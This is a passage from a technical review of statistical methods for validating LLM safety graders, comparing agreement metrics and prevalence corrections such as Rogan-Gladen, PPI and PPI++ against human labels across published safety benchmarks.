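PPI can do worse than ignoring the grader altogether. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a multiplier, λ, which controls how far the estimate relies on the grader:

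estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on the benchmark − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. PPI++ uses the value that minimizes the variance, so with enough data it is essentially never worse than either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that Rogan-Gladen is the case λ = 1/J when the error rates come from the same sample. In the example with a 9% flag rate, Rogan-Gladen gives 6.6% and PPI++ gives about 5.5%.

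The table gives 95% margins of error for a true rate of 5%, with 1,000 randomly chosen human labels and 10,000 graded responses:

| Method | λ for A | Margin with A (points) | λ for B | Margin with B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| PPI++ | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| PPI | 1 | 1.45 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.32 | 1.85 | 1.58 | 1.50 |

With either grader, a team that applied Rogan-Gladen to a random sample would get a worse estimate than if it discarded the grader and reported the human rate. This is because Rogan-Gladen uses the human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, not to measure directly how common harm is. PPI++ uses them for both. It is a weighted average of the Rogan-Gladen estimate and the human rate, and on a very large benchmark the weight on Rogan-Gladen is λ × J, which equals MCC².

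With Grader A, plain PPI also does worse than the human labels alone. When harm is rare, PPI helps only if the grader and the humans disagree on clearly fewer responses than the humans call harmful. Grader A disagrees with the humans on 48 responses, and the humans called 50 harmful, so PPI doesn't help here.

Rogan-Gladen's large advantage is that the labelled set can have a different prevalence from the benchmark. Suppose a team checks Grader A on the balanced set and then uses it on a benchmark where it flags 7.8%. Its error rates are the same on both, so Rogan-Gladen still gives 5.0%. PPI would add the eight points by which A underestimated the harm rate on the balanced set and report 15.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirmed this advantage in a simulation that held the benchmark's true rate at 50% and varied the labelled set's from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen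 stayed unbiased, but the alternatives, including PPI, did not. The way a team samples its labelled set therefore limits which correction it can use.

### How the corrections perform

The main simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* used a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels. Over 10,000 repetitions, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

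The paper then tested the correction on data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the human votes on a random 10% of them served as the labelled set. Across 100 random splits, the corrected intervals covered the true win rates of six models 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

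The paper also gives a condition for when the corrected rate beats a direct human estimate using the same labels. With a large labelled set and an unlimited benchmark, the condition simplifies to MCC² of at least one half, the same threshold that Feng and colleagues found for certifying a model close to the limit. None of seven judges met it on Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

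Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, Rogan-Gladen always has a higher variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect, and no well-behaved estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ for yes-or-no labels. Their simulations drew 2,000 responses at a time and labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of them. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. With a judge that was right 60% of the time on each class, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The simulated judges were much weaker than most safety graders, with specificity of at most 80%, and the true rate was never below 10%. The methods rank in the same order for Graders A and B, but the differences are smaller.

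Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena data, for three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, and treated 10% of the votes as known. Over 1,000 splits, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The raw rate's interval never contained the true value in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. This is good evidence against publishing raw rates, and against using Rogan-Gladen with a weak judge and about 40 to 50 labels. But it doesn't support using the judges, because the ordinary formula applied to the known human votes alone would give an interval only 24 to 26 points wide.

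### One calibration for two models

Rogan-Gladen could reduce labelling work because a team can measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. Fiedler, who works at the job site Indeed, tested what happens when the error rates differ between models. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions in four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. A judge then graded whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, led to the right answer. A third of the questions served as the labelled set. The version of Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an older model and Gemma a new one.

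With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were as follows. Gaps are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| Subject | J on Gemma | J on Qwen | True gap | Raw judge | Shared Rogan-Gladen | Separate Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
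| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

Biology is the worst case. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Qwen, the weaker model, looked better. Sharing the calibration made this worse, because the correction then divides the raw gap by J, which enlarges the gap but can't fix its sign. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, and the 95% interval (−49 to −19) is entirely on the wrong side of zero. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made the same mistake, with a J of 0.18 on Gemma 3 and 0.53 on Qwen.

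Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53. PPI++, also with separate labels, got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size, and its interval (6 to 24) narrowly excluded the true value. PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels when J is near zero, so the most likely explanation is that the labelled third of the questions happened to favour Gemma, though a single split isn't enough to confirm this.

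The law results show that a comparison can be accurate even when the measurements behind it are badly wrong. The judge put Gemma's accuracy at 72% when it was 33%, and Qwen's at 70% when it was 31%. Because both errors were 39 points, they cancelled, and the raw gap between the models was almost exactly right.

Fiedler also ran simulations with a true gap of five points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, shared Rogan-Gladen had a larger error than the raw judge, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++ with separate labels held up throughout. The formula behind these failures gives the error in one model's corrected rate when the calibration comes from another:

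error = [true rate × difference in sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × difference in false-alarm rate] / J

Every mismatch grows by a factor of 1/J. Fiedler therefore wants authors to report J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. He also wants them to weaken their claims if J is low or the difference is clearly not zero.

The difference in J is not a reliable warning on its own, though. If a grader has both higher sensitivity and a higher false-alarm rate on one model, the two differences partly cancel in J but add up in the error. In Engineering, which comes close to this case, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the judge's specificity was 0.64 on Gemma and 0.80 on Qwen, a difference well beyond chance. The shared correction turned a 1-point gap into a 21-point gap. Fiedler does say that a difference near zero is necessary but not sufficient,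 and asks for sensitivity and specificity as well.

In safety testing, the false-alarm rate deserves most of the attention, because at a true rate of 5% it has 19 times the weight of sensitivity in the formula. In the earlier case of two equally harmful models, Grader A has a false-alarm rate of 4% on one and 5% on the other. Applying the same correction to both would give harm rates of 5.0% and 6.3%, widening the false gap from 1 point to 1.3. A team would need human labels on about 6,700 harmless responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in false-alarm rates, and with that many labels it could compare the models directly.

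### What a single coefficient is still good for

A team that corrects its rates no longer needs a coefficient to justify them, but it still has to decide whether to use a grader and which one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for two-class labels, MCC determines the most a grader can help. However many responses the grader labels, no unbiased method can get more precision from a random sample of human labels than a sample 1 / (1 − MCC²) times as large would give on its own. At 5% prevalence, 1,000 human labels can be at most as precise as about 1,620 when combined with Grader A's labels, or 1,970 with Grader B's. A team that plans to publish a PPI++ estimate should therefore choose B, although A has the higher J.

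Raw agreement doesn't show how many human labels a grader can save. A grader that flagged a random 5% of the rare set would have high raw agreement and report the right rate on average, yet it would save no labels. Dorner and colleagues also show that 95% agreement allows the reported rate to be off by up to five points in either direction, so it guarantees the correct ranking of two models only when they are more than ten points apart.

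They also prove that MCC² can't exceed one half if the grader's raw agreement is no higher than the evaluated model's own score. In a safety test, that score is the share of safe responses, which is also Grader C's raw agreement. A grader that can't beat C on raw agreement can therefore at most double the value of the human labels. In experiments with 2024 models on general knowledge and chat, the maximum gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one.

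J is useful more narrowly, for measuring how much the Rogan-Gladen correction magnifies any mistake in the error rates. None of these formulas includes kappa, AC1, AMI or ARI.

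## Are the human labels the truth or one more opinion?

These positions differ first on whether the human labels are the truth. Kappa and related measures treat the grader and the human as two fallible raters, while Youden's J, expected cost and the rate corrections take the human labels as correct. This matters because J's main advantage over kappa is that it doesn't depend on prevalence, and it loses that advantage once the human labels contain errors.

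### A flawless grader and a fallible human

Suppose a grader labels every response correctly, and a team checks it against one person who catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In a set of 2,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, the person flags 95 harmful responses and 38 harmless ones. If the team takes these labels as the truth, it counts 95 true positives, 38 false negatives, 5 false positives and 1,862 true negatives. All 43 disagreements are the person's mistakes, but the team treats them as the grader's and gets a J of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.80. If 1,000 of the 2,000 responses are harmful, the counts in the same order are 950, 20, 50 and 980, and both scores are 0.93.

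| Truly harmful | J of the flawless grader | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.93 |

J now depends on prevalence, and at low prevalence it falls further than kappa does. The grader's measured sensitivity equals the person's precision (the share of the person's flags that are correct), and that precision drops when harm is rare.

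If the person's errors and the grader's are unrelated, the effect has a simple form. Let x be the true share of harmful responses and h the share that the person calls harmful. Then:

measured J = grader's true J × person's true J × x(1 − x) / (h(1 − h))

The terms after the grader's true J are the same for every grader on that labelled set, so human errors of this kind lower the measured J without changing the ranking. The same is true of MCC, because the measured MCC is the grader's true MCC multiplied by the person's. A team that only wants to choose a grader can therefore tolerate some of these errors.

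A team can't correct a published rate, because the correction uses J. On a benchmark with 5% harmful responses, the flawless grader flags 5%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula changes this correct 5% to 6.65%, the rate the person would have reported. On a benchmark where half of the responses are harmful, the formula changes a correct 50% to 70%. Rogan-Gladen's advantage when the labelled set and the benchmark differ in prevalence therefore holds only if the human labels are right.

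The problem is worse when the grader's errors are related to the person's. A grader that copied all 43 of the person's mistakes would score 1 on both J and kappa, higher than the flawless grader. Something like this could happen when a developer trains a grader on labels from similar raters.

### How much people disagree about harm

Those error rates are realistic. At 5% prevalence, two people who independently made errors at those rates would have a kappa of 0.66 with each other. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kappa for two annotators who judged whether 1,050 responses complied with a malicious request. One annotator flagged 161 responses and the other 103. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged 163, and its kappa was 0.825 with the first annotator and 0.667 with the second.

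If a team has to treat one annotator's labels as the truth, J depends on which annotator it picks. In the counts behind these figures, the first annotator has a J of 0.83 when scored against the second, but the second has a J of 0.57 when scored against the first. Kappa is 0.664 either way. The choice also affects any correction to the grader's harm rate, which was 15.5% in this sample. Using the first annotator's labels would leave it almost unchanged, at 15.3%, while using the second's would cut it to 9.8%.

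Agreement varies widely with the material. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), people rated how harmful responses were, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on whether prompts were harmful, but it deliberately collected borderline prompts that a strong classifier had misclassified. On DICES-350, a set of conversations that people from many backgrounds rated for safety, alpha is only 0.20. Refusals seem easier, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.85 in the two studies described earlier. Because prevalence differed too, these figures are only a rough guide to how hard each task is.

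Labels with only moderate agreement can still be useful. When *Paved with True Intents* replaced the original labels on its training prompts with its annotators' combined labels, the classifiers' average F1 on held-out data rose slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

Even a perfect grader can't reach a kappa of 1 with fallible people, so many researchers compare grader-human agreement with human-human agreement. The multiplication rule for MCC shows why this makes sense. If errors are unrelated, the MCC between two equally skilled people is the square of their MCC with the truth, while the MCC between the grader and either person is the grader's MCC with the truth times the person's. Grader-human agreement is therefore higher exactly when the grader's MCC with the truth is higher than theirs. In the example, the flawless grader has a kappa of 0.80 with a person,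 compared with 0.66 between two such people.

*Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) used this yardstick for a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering users or claiming human experiences. Six people labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each response. Kappa was 0.71 between the grader, Claude Opus 4.6, and the human raters, and 0.76 between the human raters themselves. The paper concludes that the grader agrees with people about as consistently as people agree with each other. That is plausible, but with 90 responses, the 95% interval for the kappa between human raters alone runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

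In a second study of 180 responses, 20 for each of nine rules, agreement was 0.65 between the grader and the people and 0.73 between the two people. These pooled figures hid large differences between rules. On flattery, the two people agreed on 90% of responses, but the grader agreed with them on only 70%. On speech that imitates human hesitations or slang, the grader agreed with the people more often (82.5%) than they did with each other (75%). Huang and colleagues had revised the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, which may have raised its agreement with the people. GPT-5.4, using the same revised rules, reached only 0.44.

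The choice of grader changed the published violation rates much more than it changed the ranking of models. GPT-5.4 gave every model a rate 2 to 13 points higher than Claude did, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.975.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) formally tests whether models agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, though for question answering and not for safety. Three experts and 54 models scored 1,994 answers against reference answers as wrong, partly right or right. The average kappa between experts was 0.80. Each model's test score is its average kappa with the experts minus that 0.80, divided by the standard deviation of the three expert-expert kappas. The 23 models that scored between -1 and 1 count as "human-like", and the four that scored above 1 count as "super-consistent".

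A standard deviation calculated from only three numbers is unreliable. The published scores imply a standard deviation of about 0.02, so tiny differences in kappa decide a model's category. The test also becomes easier to pass if one expert is careless, because that lowers the human average and widens the spread. Han and colleagues suggest that super-consistent models may either be more reliable or make judgements that are too simple. The multiplication rule supports greater reliability if errors are unrelated, but shared mistakes would produce the same result.

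### Testing whether a grader can replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a team would do better to use the model than to hire another person. Their test has five steps:

1. At least three people and the grader label the same 50 to 100 responses.
2. The team sets one person aside. For each response, it works out what share of the remaining people chose the grader's label, and what share chose the label of the person set aside.
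3. It calculates how often the grader did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
4. It tests whether the grader's figure exceeds the person's figure minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the grader is. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. It repeats this for each person, adjusting for the number of tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

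The test can be run without known correct answers, and it doesn't hold the grader to a standard that people can't meet. But the result depends heavily on the allowance. In one analysis of four models, nearly all failed on every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05, and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3.

Rare labels cause a more serious problem. Suppose three flawless people label 100 responses, five of them harmful, and Grader C never flags anything. C ties with each person on the 95 harmless responses and loses on the five harmful ones. Its disadvantage of 0.05 is within the crowd-worker allowance of 0.1, and with 100 responses the difference is statistically significant, so C passes.

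Calderon and colleagues recognize that a model which always gives the most common label can pass. They propose weighting each response by the inverse of how common its majority label is. The five harmful responses then carry half of the weight, as they would in balanced accuracy. C's disadvantage rises to 0.5, and C fails. The weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the 100 weighted responses are worth only about 19 unweighted ones.

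*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that doesn't need the same people to label every response. It repeatedly resamples the labelled set, draws three human labels for each response, and replaces one of them with the grader's. The grader passes if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement lowers alpha by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha).

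Because alpha corrects for chance, Grader C would fail this test even without reweighting. With three people like the one in the example and 5% prevalence, putting in C's labels would lower alpha from 0.66 to 0.31, and the test allows a drop of only 0.03. Chance correction is appropriate here because the test treats the people and the grader as interchangeable raters.

There is also some evidence that the newer test picks out accurate models. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method on a set of images with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. However, the test can't detect errors that people and the model share, and its result means little when people hardly agree. In simulations, a random grader began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and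 colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

### What a majority vote hides

Teams with several labels per response usually settle disagreements by majority vote. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, argue that this lumps together three causes of disagreement that need different remedies. Annotators may misunderstand the task or make mistakes, which calls for training and quality control. The policy may be ambiguous and need clearer wording. For example, a ban on offensive language may not specify whether it covers quoting such language in a lesson. Annotators may also hold different values, in which case someone has to decide whose view counts.

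Misunderstandings are especially damaging when harm is rare. Oesterling and colleagues note that annotators sometimes judge the user's request when they should judge only the response. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, about half of the requests were malicious, but under 4% of the responses were harmful. An annotator who made this mistake on one response in 25 would wrongly flag about 2% of the harmless ones, the same rate as in the worked example.

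A majority vote can correct occasional slips, but it erases differences in values. If a third of people sincerely consider a kind of response harmful, the vote will usually label it harmless, and adding voters makes that result more certain. The original alternative annotator test has the same bias. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always gives the majority label gets a perfect score.

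Omar and colleagues looked for this problem in DICES-350 by running their test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with all raters pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx raters. Failing means only that the data didn't show the model was an adequate substitute, not that the model was worse.

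### Partial refusals and "cannot assess"

Some disagreements arise because two labels are too few. If a model declines to give instructions for making a weapon but lists the materials, one annotator may call that a refusal and another may call it compliance. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forcing raters to pick one option with letting them mark every option they consider reasonable. When the instructions leave room for interpretation, a forced choice captures less information. Two annotators who both find either label defensible may pick different ones, and kappa then counts them as disagreeing even though they hold the same view.

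More categories can help in analyzing rater disagreement. A standard refusal and an answer rated "not at all harmful" are both harmless, but only the answer helps the user. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which had people rate the harmfulness of responses from eight model releases, kept the two separate when it examined where raters disagreed.

Graders and people may also decline to give a verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three common ways to handle "cannot assess" and work through an example with 100 items. With "harmful" and "harmless" in place of their labels, the counts are:

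| | Grader: harmful | Grader: harmless | Grader: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: harmful | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Human: harmless | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Each treatment gives a different score:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Human harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 70 | 0.714 | 0.416 | 57% |
| Recode as harmless | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 | 45% |
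| Keep as a third class | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 | 45%, with 20% unassessed |

The scores differ because they measure different things. Excluding these items measures agreement on the responses that both the grader and the human were willing to judge. That agreement represents all responses only if abstaining is unrelated to difficulty, which is unlikely. Recoding the items as harmless measures agreement on whether a response definitely deserves the label "harmful". A cautious team might recode them as harmful instead, which would lower kappa to 0.34 and raise the human harm rate to 65%. Keeping three classes also measures whether the grader and the human abstain on the same responses. Unless the team assigns weights, kappa then penalizes a disagreement between "harmful" and "cannot assess" as heavily as one between "harmful" and "harmless".

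None of the three is right for every purpose, so Rao and Callison-Burch want authors to state which they used and how often each side abstained. Two kappas of 0.7 aren't comparable if 40% of responses drop out of one and 5% drop out of the other.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of harm in AI counselling, excluded every response on which an annotator gave a neutral verdict. The grader then agreed with one annotator on 86.8% of 91 responses, with a kappa of 0.33, and the study describes the alignment as strong. The published precision and recall imply that this annotator called only nine of the 91 responses harmless, and that the grader flagged five of those nine as harmful. They also imply that it flagged 14 of the 23 responses the other annotator called harmless. All of these figures leave out the neutral cases, which were probably the hardest to judge.

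### Which labels would settle the matter

Repeated labels are the cheapest way to find out how far human labels can be trusted. If raters' errors are independent, a majority vote removes most of them. With three raters like the one in the worked example voting on each response, the flawless grader's J at 5% prevalence would rise from 0.71 to 0.98. J would again be nearly independent of prevalence, and the rate corrections would be safe to use. Voting won't help if all three raters misread the policy in the same way.

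Agreement figures alone can't distinguish between these cases. In the data from Mishra and colleagues, all three raters gave the same label to 948 responses. On the other 102, the second annotator disagreed with the other two 54 times, and the first annotator and the grader each did so 24 times. If all errors were unrelated, the multiplication rule would put the true MCC at about 0.91 for both the grader and the first annotator and 0.76 for the second annotator, making the second annotator the least accurate. But the figures fit equally well if the second annotator applied the policy correctly and the other two shared too broad an idea of harm.

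Experts could decide between these explanations by reading the 102 disputed responses and the policy. They should also read a random sample of the 948 unanimous ones, because any errors all three raters share would be among them. If the experts agree, their verdicts can serve as the truth, and the team can calculate J and correct its rates. If they still disagree after discussing the policy, the responses they disagree on have no single correct label, and the team should publish a harm rate for each reading of the policy.

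## Which mix of harmful and harmless responses should the score describe?

The second disagreement is about prevalence. Collot and colleagues want a score that ignores it, so that a grader gets the same score on any labelled set. Kappa's defenders want a score that describes the setting where the grader will work, because a flag is weaker evidence when harm is rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing programs that write code, supports the defenders' view, arguing that a grader doesn't have "one context-free level of quality" and that a kappa published without the class shares omits the quantities that determined it.

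If a grader's error rates stay the same across different mixes of harmful and harmless responses, a team can measure them on whatever mix is convenient and calculate every score for the mix it cares about.

### Rebuilding the table at another prevalence

Suppose a team has tested Grader A only on the balanced set, where it caught 400 of 500 harmful responses and flagged 20 of 500 harmless ones. In use, the team expects 5% of responses to be harmful. For 1,000 such responses:

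- true positives = 50 × 0.80 = 40
- false negatives = 50 × 0.20 = 10
- false positives = 950 × 0.04 = 38
- true negatives = 950 × 0.96 = 912

These are exactly the counts of the rare set, so every score comes out as it did there, including a kappa of 0.601.

Weighting the responses gives the same result. Each harmful response in the balanced set counts as 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 of a response, and each harmless one as 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 responses. With software that accepts weights, the team doesn't have to write out the new table.

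The labelled set still limits how precise the rebuilt scores are. The balanced set has ten times as many harmful responses as the rare set, so it estimates J much more precisely (a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.80, against 0.65 to 0.87). The interval for the rebuilt kappa, about 0.51 to 0.69, is almost as wide as the one from the rare set. This is because kappa at 5% prevalence depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, and the balanced set has only 500 harmless responses from which to estimate that rate.

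### How developers have validated safety graders

A reader can rebuild a published table only with both error rates, or with figures that imply them. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for automated red-teaming, reports only raw agreement with human labels: 93.2% for its main classifier and 88.6% for a second one that researchers may use while developing attacks. It says these rates correspond to 41 and 51 errors, but 41 errors at 93.2% agreement would imply about 600 labels, while 51 errors at 88.6% would imply about 450. Raw agreement also doesn't show how many errors are misses and how many are false alarms, so a reader can't calculate J, kappa, MCC or AC1 from it.

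*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) rates harm by degree, on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares graders by their average error on 1,361 responses, taking the median rating from five people as the truth. About 24% of those responses had a median rating above zero. This share follows from the average errors of the paper's rubric-based grader, which were 0.077 overall, 0.039 on responses that people rated zero, and 0.196 on the rest. The figures for two other graders give nearly the same share.

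Because three-quarters of the ratings are zero, average error makes a grader that rarely flags anything look better than it is. OpenAI's moderation tool had a lower average error than a judge called PAIR (0.197 against 0.205). But on the responses that people considered at least partly harmful, its error was 0.761, compared with 0.224 for PAIR.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) published enough detail to reconstruct the mix of harmful and harmless responses it used to compare graders. Three experts, who agreed with each other about 95% of the time, labelled 200 responses to adversarial prompts, and the benchmark added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. The error rates of all six graders are consistent with a set of 110 harmful and 190 harmless responses.

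*WildGuard* (2024) collected three annotations for each of 1,725 test items. Fleiss's kappa among the annotators was 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.50 on whether it was harmful. The WildGuard classifier's F1 was 0.886 for refusals and 0.754 for harmful responses. The other scores can't be calculated from F1, even when the class shares are known, because many combinations of misses and false alarms give the same F1.

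F1 can also mislead when a paper misreports how many responses are harmful. For a second test set of 446 responses, *WildGuard* lists 368 as harmful and 78 as benign. But it also counts 178 refusals among nearly the same responses, and refusals are rarely harmful, so the two figures are probably swapped. The correct count matters for interpreting the classifier's F1 of 0.947, because a grader that flagged everything would score 0.90 if 368 responses were harmful and 0.30 if 78 were.

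Later guard models and system cards are no easier to check. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 on public benchmarks. Its model has a strict mode that counts controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. The published average uses the better mode for each benchmark, so anyone who must choose one mode in advance should expect a lower figure. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists violation rates of 0.00 for harmful chat requests and 0.01 to 0.02 when users add a jailbreak. Rates that low rule out a high false-alarm rate on those responses, but they are equally consistent with a safe model and a grader that misses violations.

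Some smaller studies report more detail. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested GPT-4 as a judge on 100 responses, with 93% agreement among three experts. GPT-4's error rates imply that 38 of the responses were harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested WildGuard as a refusal grader on responses to 450 prompts. WildGuard's raw agreement with each of three annotators was about as high as the annotators' agreement with each other.

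In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts labelled 270 responses, with a kappa of 0.69 between them. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, but these are shares of all 270 responses (10 and 26 of them). Together with the judge's precision of 94.4%, these counts imply about 194 harmful responses and 76 harmless ones, so the judge flagged about 13% of the harmless responses and missed about 13% of the harmful ones. The paper calls its attack success rates conservative lower bounds, but with these error rates that is true only when more than about half of the responses are harmful. If a safer model produces a smaller share, the judge would overstate the rate.

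The table gives the scores for the checks whose counts can be recovered. The last two columns rebuild each one at 5% prevalence:

| Check and grader | Labels | Harmful | J | Kappa | MCC | AC1 | Kappa at 5% | Precision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakBench*, Llama-3-70B | 300 | 37% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| *JailbreakBench*, GPT-4 | 300 | 37% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
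| *JailbreakBench*, HarmBench classifier | 300 | 37% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, GPT-4 | 100 | 38% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 72% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Every set has a far higher share of harmful responses than a well-behaved model would produce, and every kappa falls steeply when only 5% of responses are harmful. On such a model's responses, more than half of each grader's flags would be false alarms. In *JailbreakBench*, Llama-3-70B has slightly higher raw agreement than GPT-4, but GPT-4 has the higher kappa at 5%. The two graders differ by only three false alarms and four misses, so neither ranking is reliable.

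Small labeled sets make the last two columns very uncertain. In the check with 100 labels, GPT-4 flagged 3 of 62 harmless responses, so its false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 1.7% and 13%. Its precision at 5% prevalence could then be between about 0.26 and 0.73.

### When error rates don't carry over

The rebuilt columns also assume that a grader makes mistakes at the same rates on new material, which was far from true for the HarmBench classifier. In *JailbreakBench*, it caught 87% of harmful responses and flagged 27% of harmless ones. At those rates, kappa would be 0.17 if 4.6% of responses were harmful, as in Wan and colleagues' labelled set. On that set, the classifier actually caught 56% of harmful responses and flagged only 0.6% of harmless ones, for a kappa of 0.65. The false alarm rates probably differ because the two sets contain different kinds of harmless responses. *JailbreakBench*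 notes that many of the classifier's false alarms came from the 100 examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones, whereas most harmless responses in an ordinary safety test are plain refusals.

A change in raw agreement or F1 from one labelled set to another doesn't by itself show that the grader's error rates have changed. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the StrongREJECT grader's accuracy rose from 89.5% on one set to 93.0% on another, while its F1 fell from 0.898 to 0.850. These figures imply that about half of the responses in the first set were harmful, compared with 20% to 27% in the second. That smaller share is enough to lower F1 even if the grader makes fewer mistakes.

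Agreement can depend on which model is evaluated. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared Llama Guard with human labels on responses from five models. For four of them, raw agreement was between 77% and 79%, but kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.53. Differences in the mix of harmful and harmless responses could alone explain that range. A grader with 78% sensitivity and 78% specificity would produce figures close to all four if the more common label applied to between two-thirds and 97% of responses, depending on the model. But no mix would give such a grader the 93% agreement and kappa of 0.83 that Llama Guard reached on the fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, so its error rates there must have been different. Differences in error rates like this one undermined the shared corrections that Fiedler tested.

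A grader's errors can depend on the kind of request. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) had two people label 300 responses as refusals or not, with a kappa of 0.78. The automatic labels put the refusal rate at 16.7% on benign prompts and 82.0% on harmful ones, while the settled human labels put it at 23.3% and 76.7%. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the two sources differ by less than one point, but the automatic labels made the model look better on each, with fewer needless refusals and more warranted ones. A single pair of error rates for the whole set would hide this difference between benign and harmful prompts.

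The grader's accuracy also varied with the language. Qwen3Guard was right on 95% of responses in Levantine Arabic but on 77.5% of those in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals. Human raters also found Arabizi hard, agreeing with each other only 75% of the time.

A grader's error rates can vary with the category of harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved documents. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than two other graders did, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. Pairwise kappas among the three ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. These comparisons can't show which grader was wrong, but because ShieldGemma flagged fewer responses than the others in some categories and more in others, at least one grader's error rates must differ between categories.

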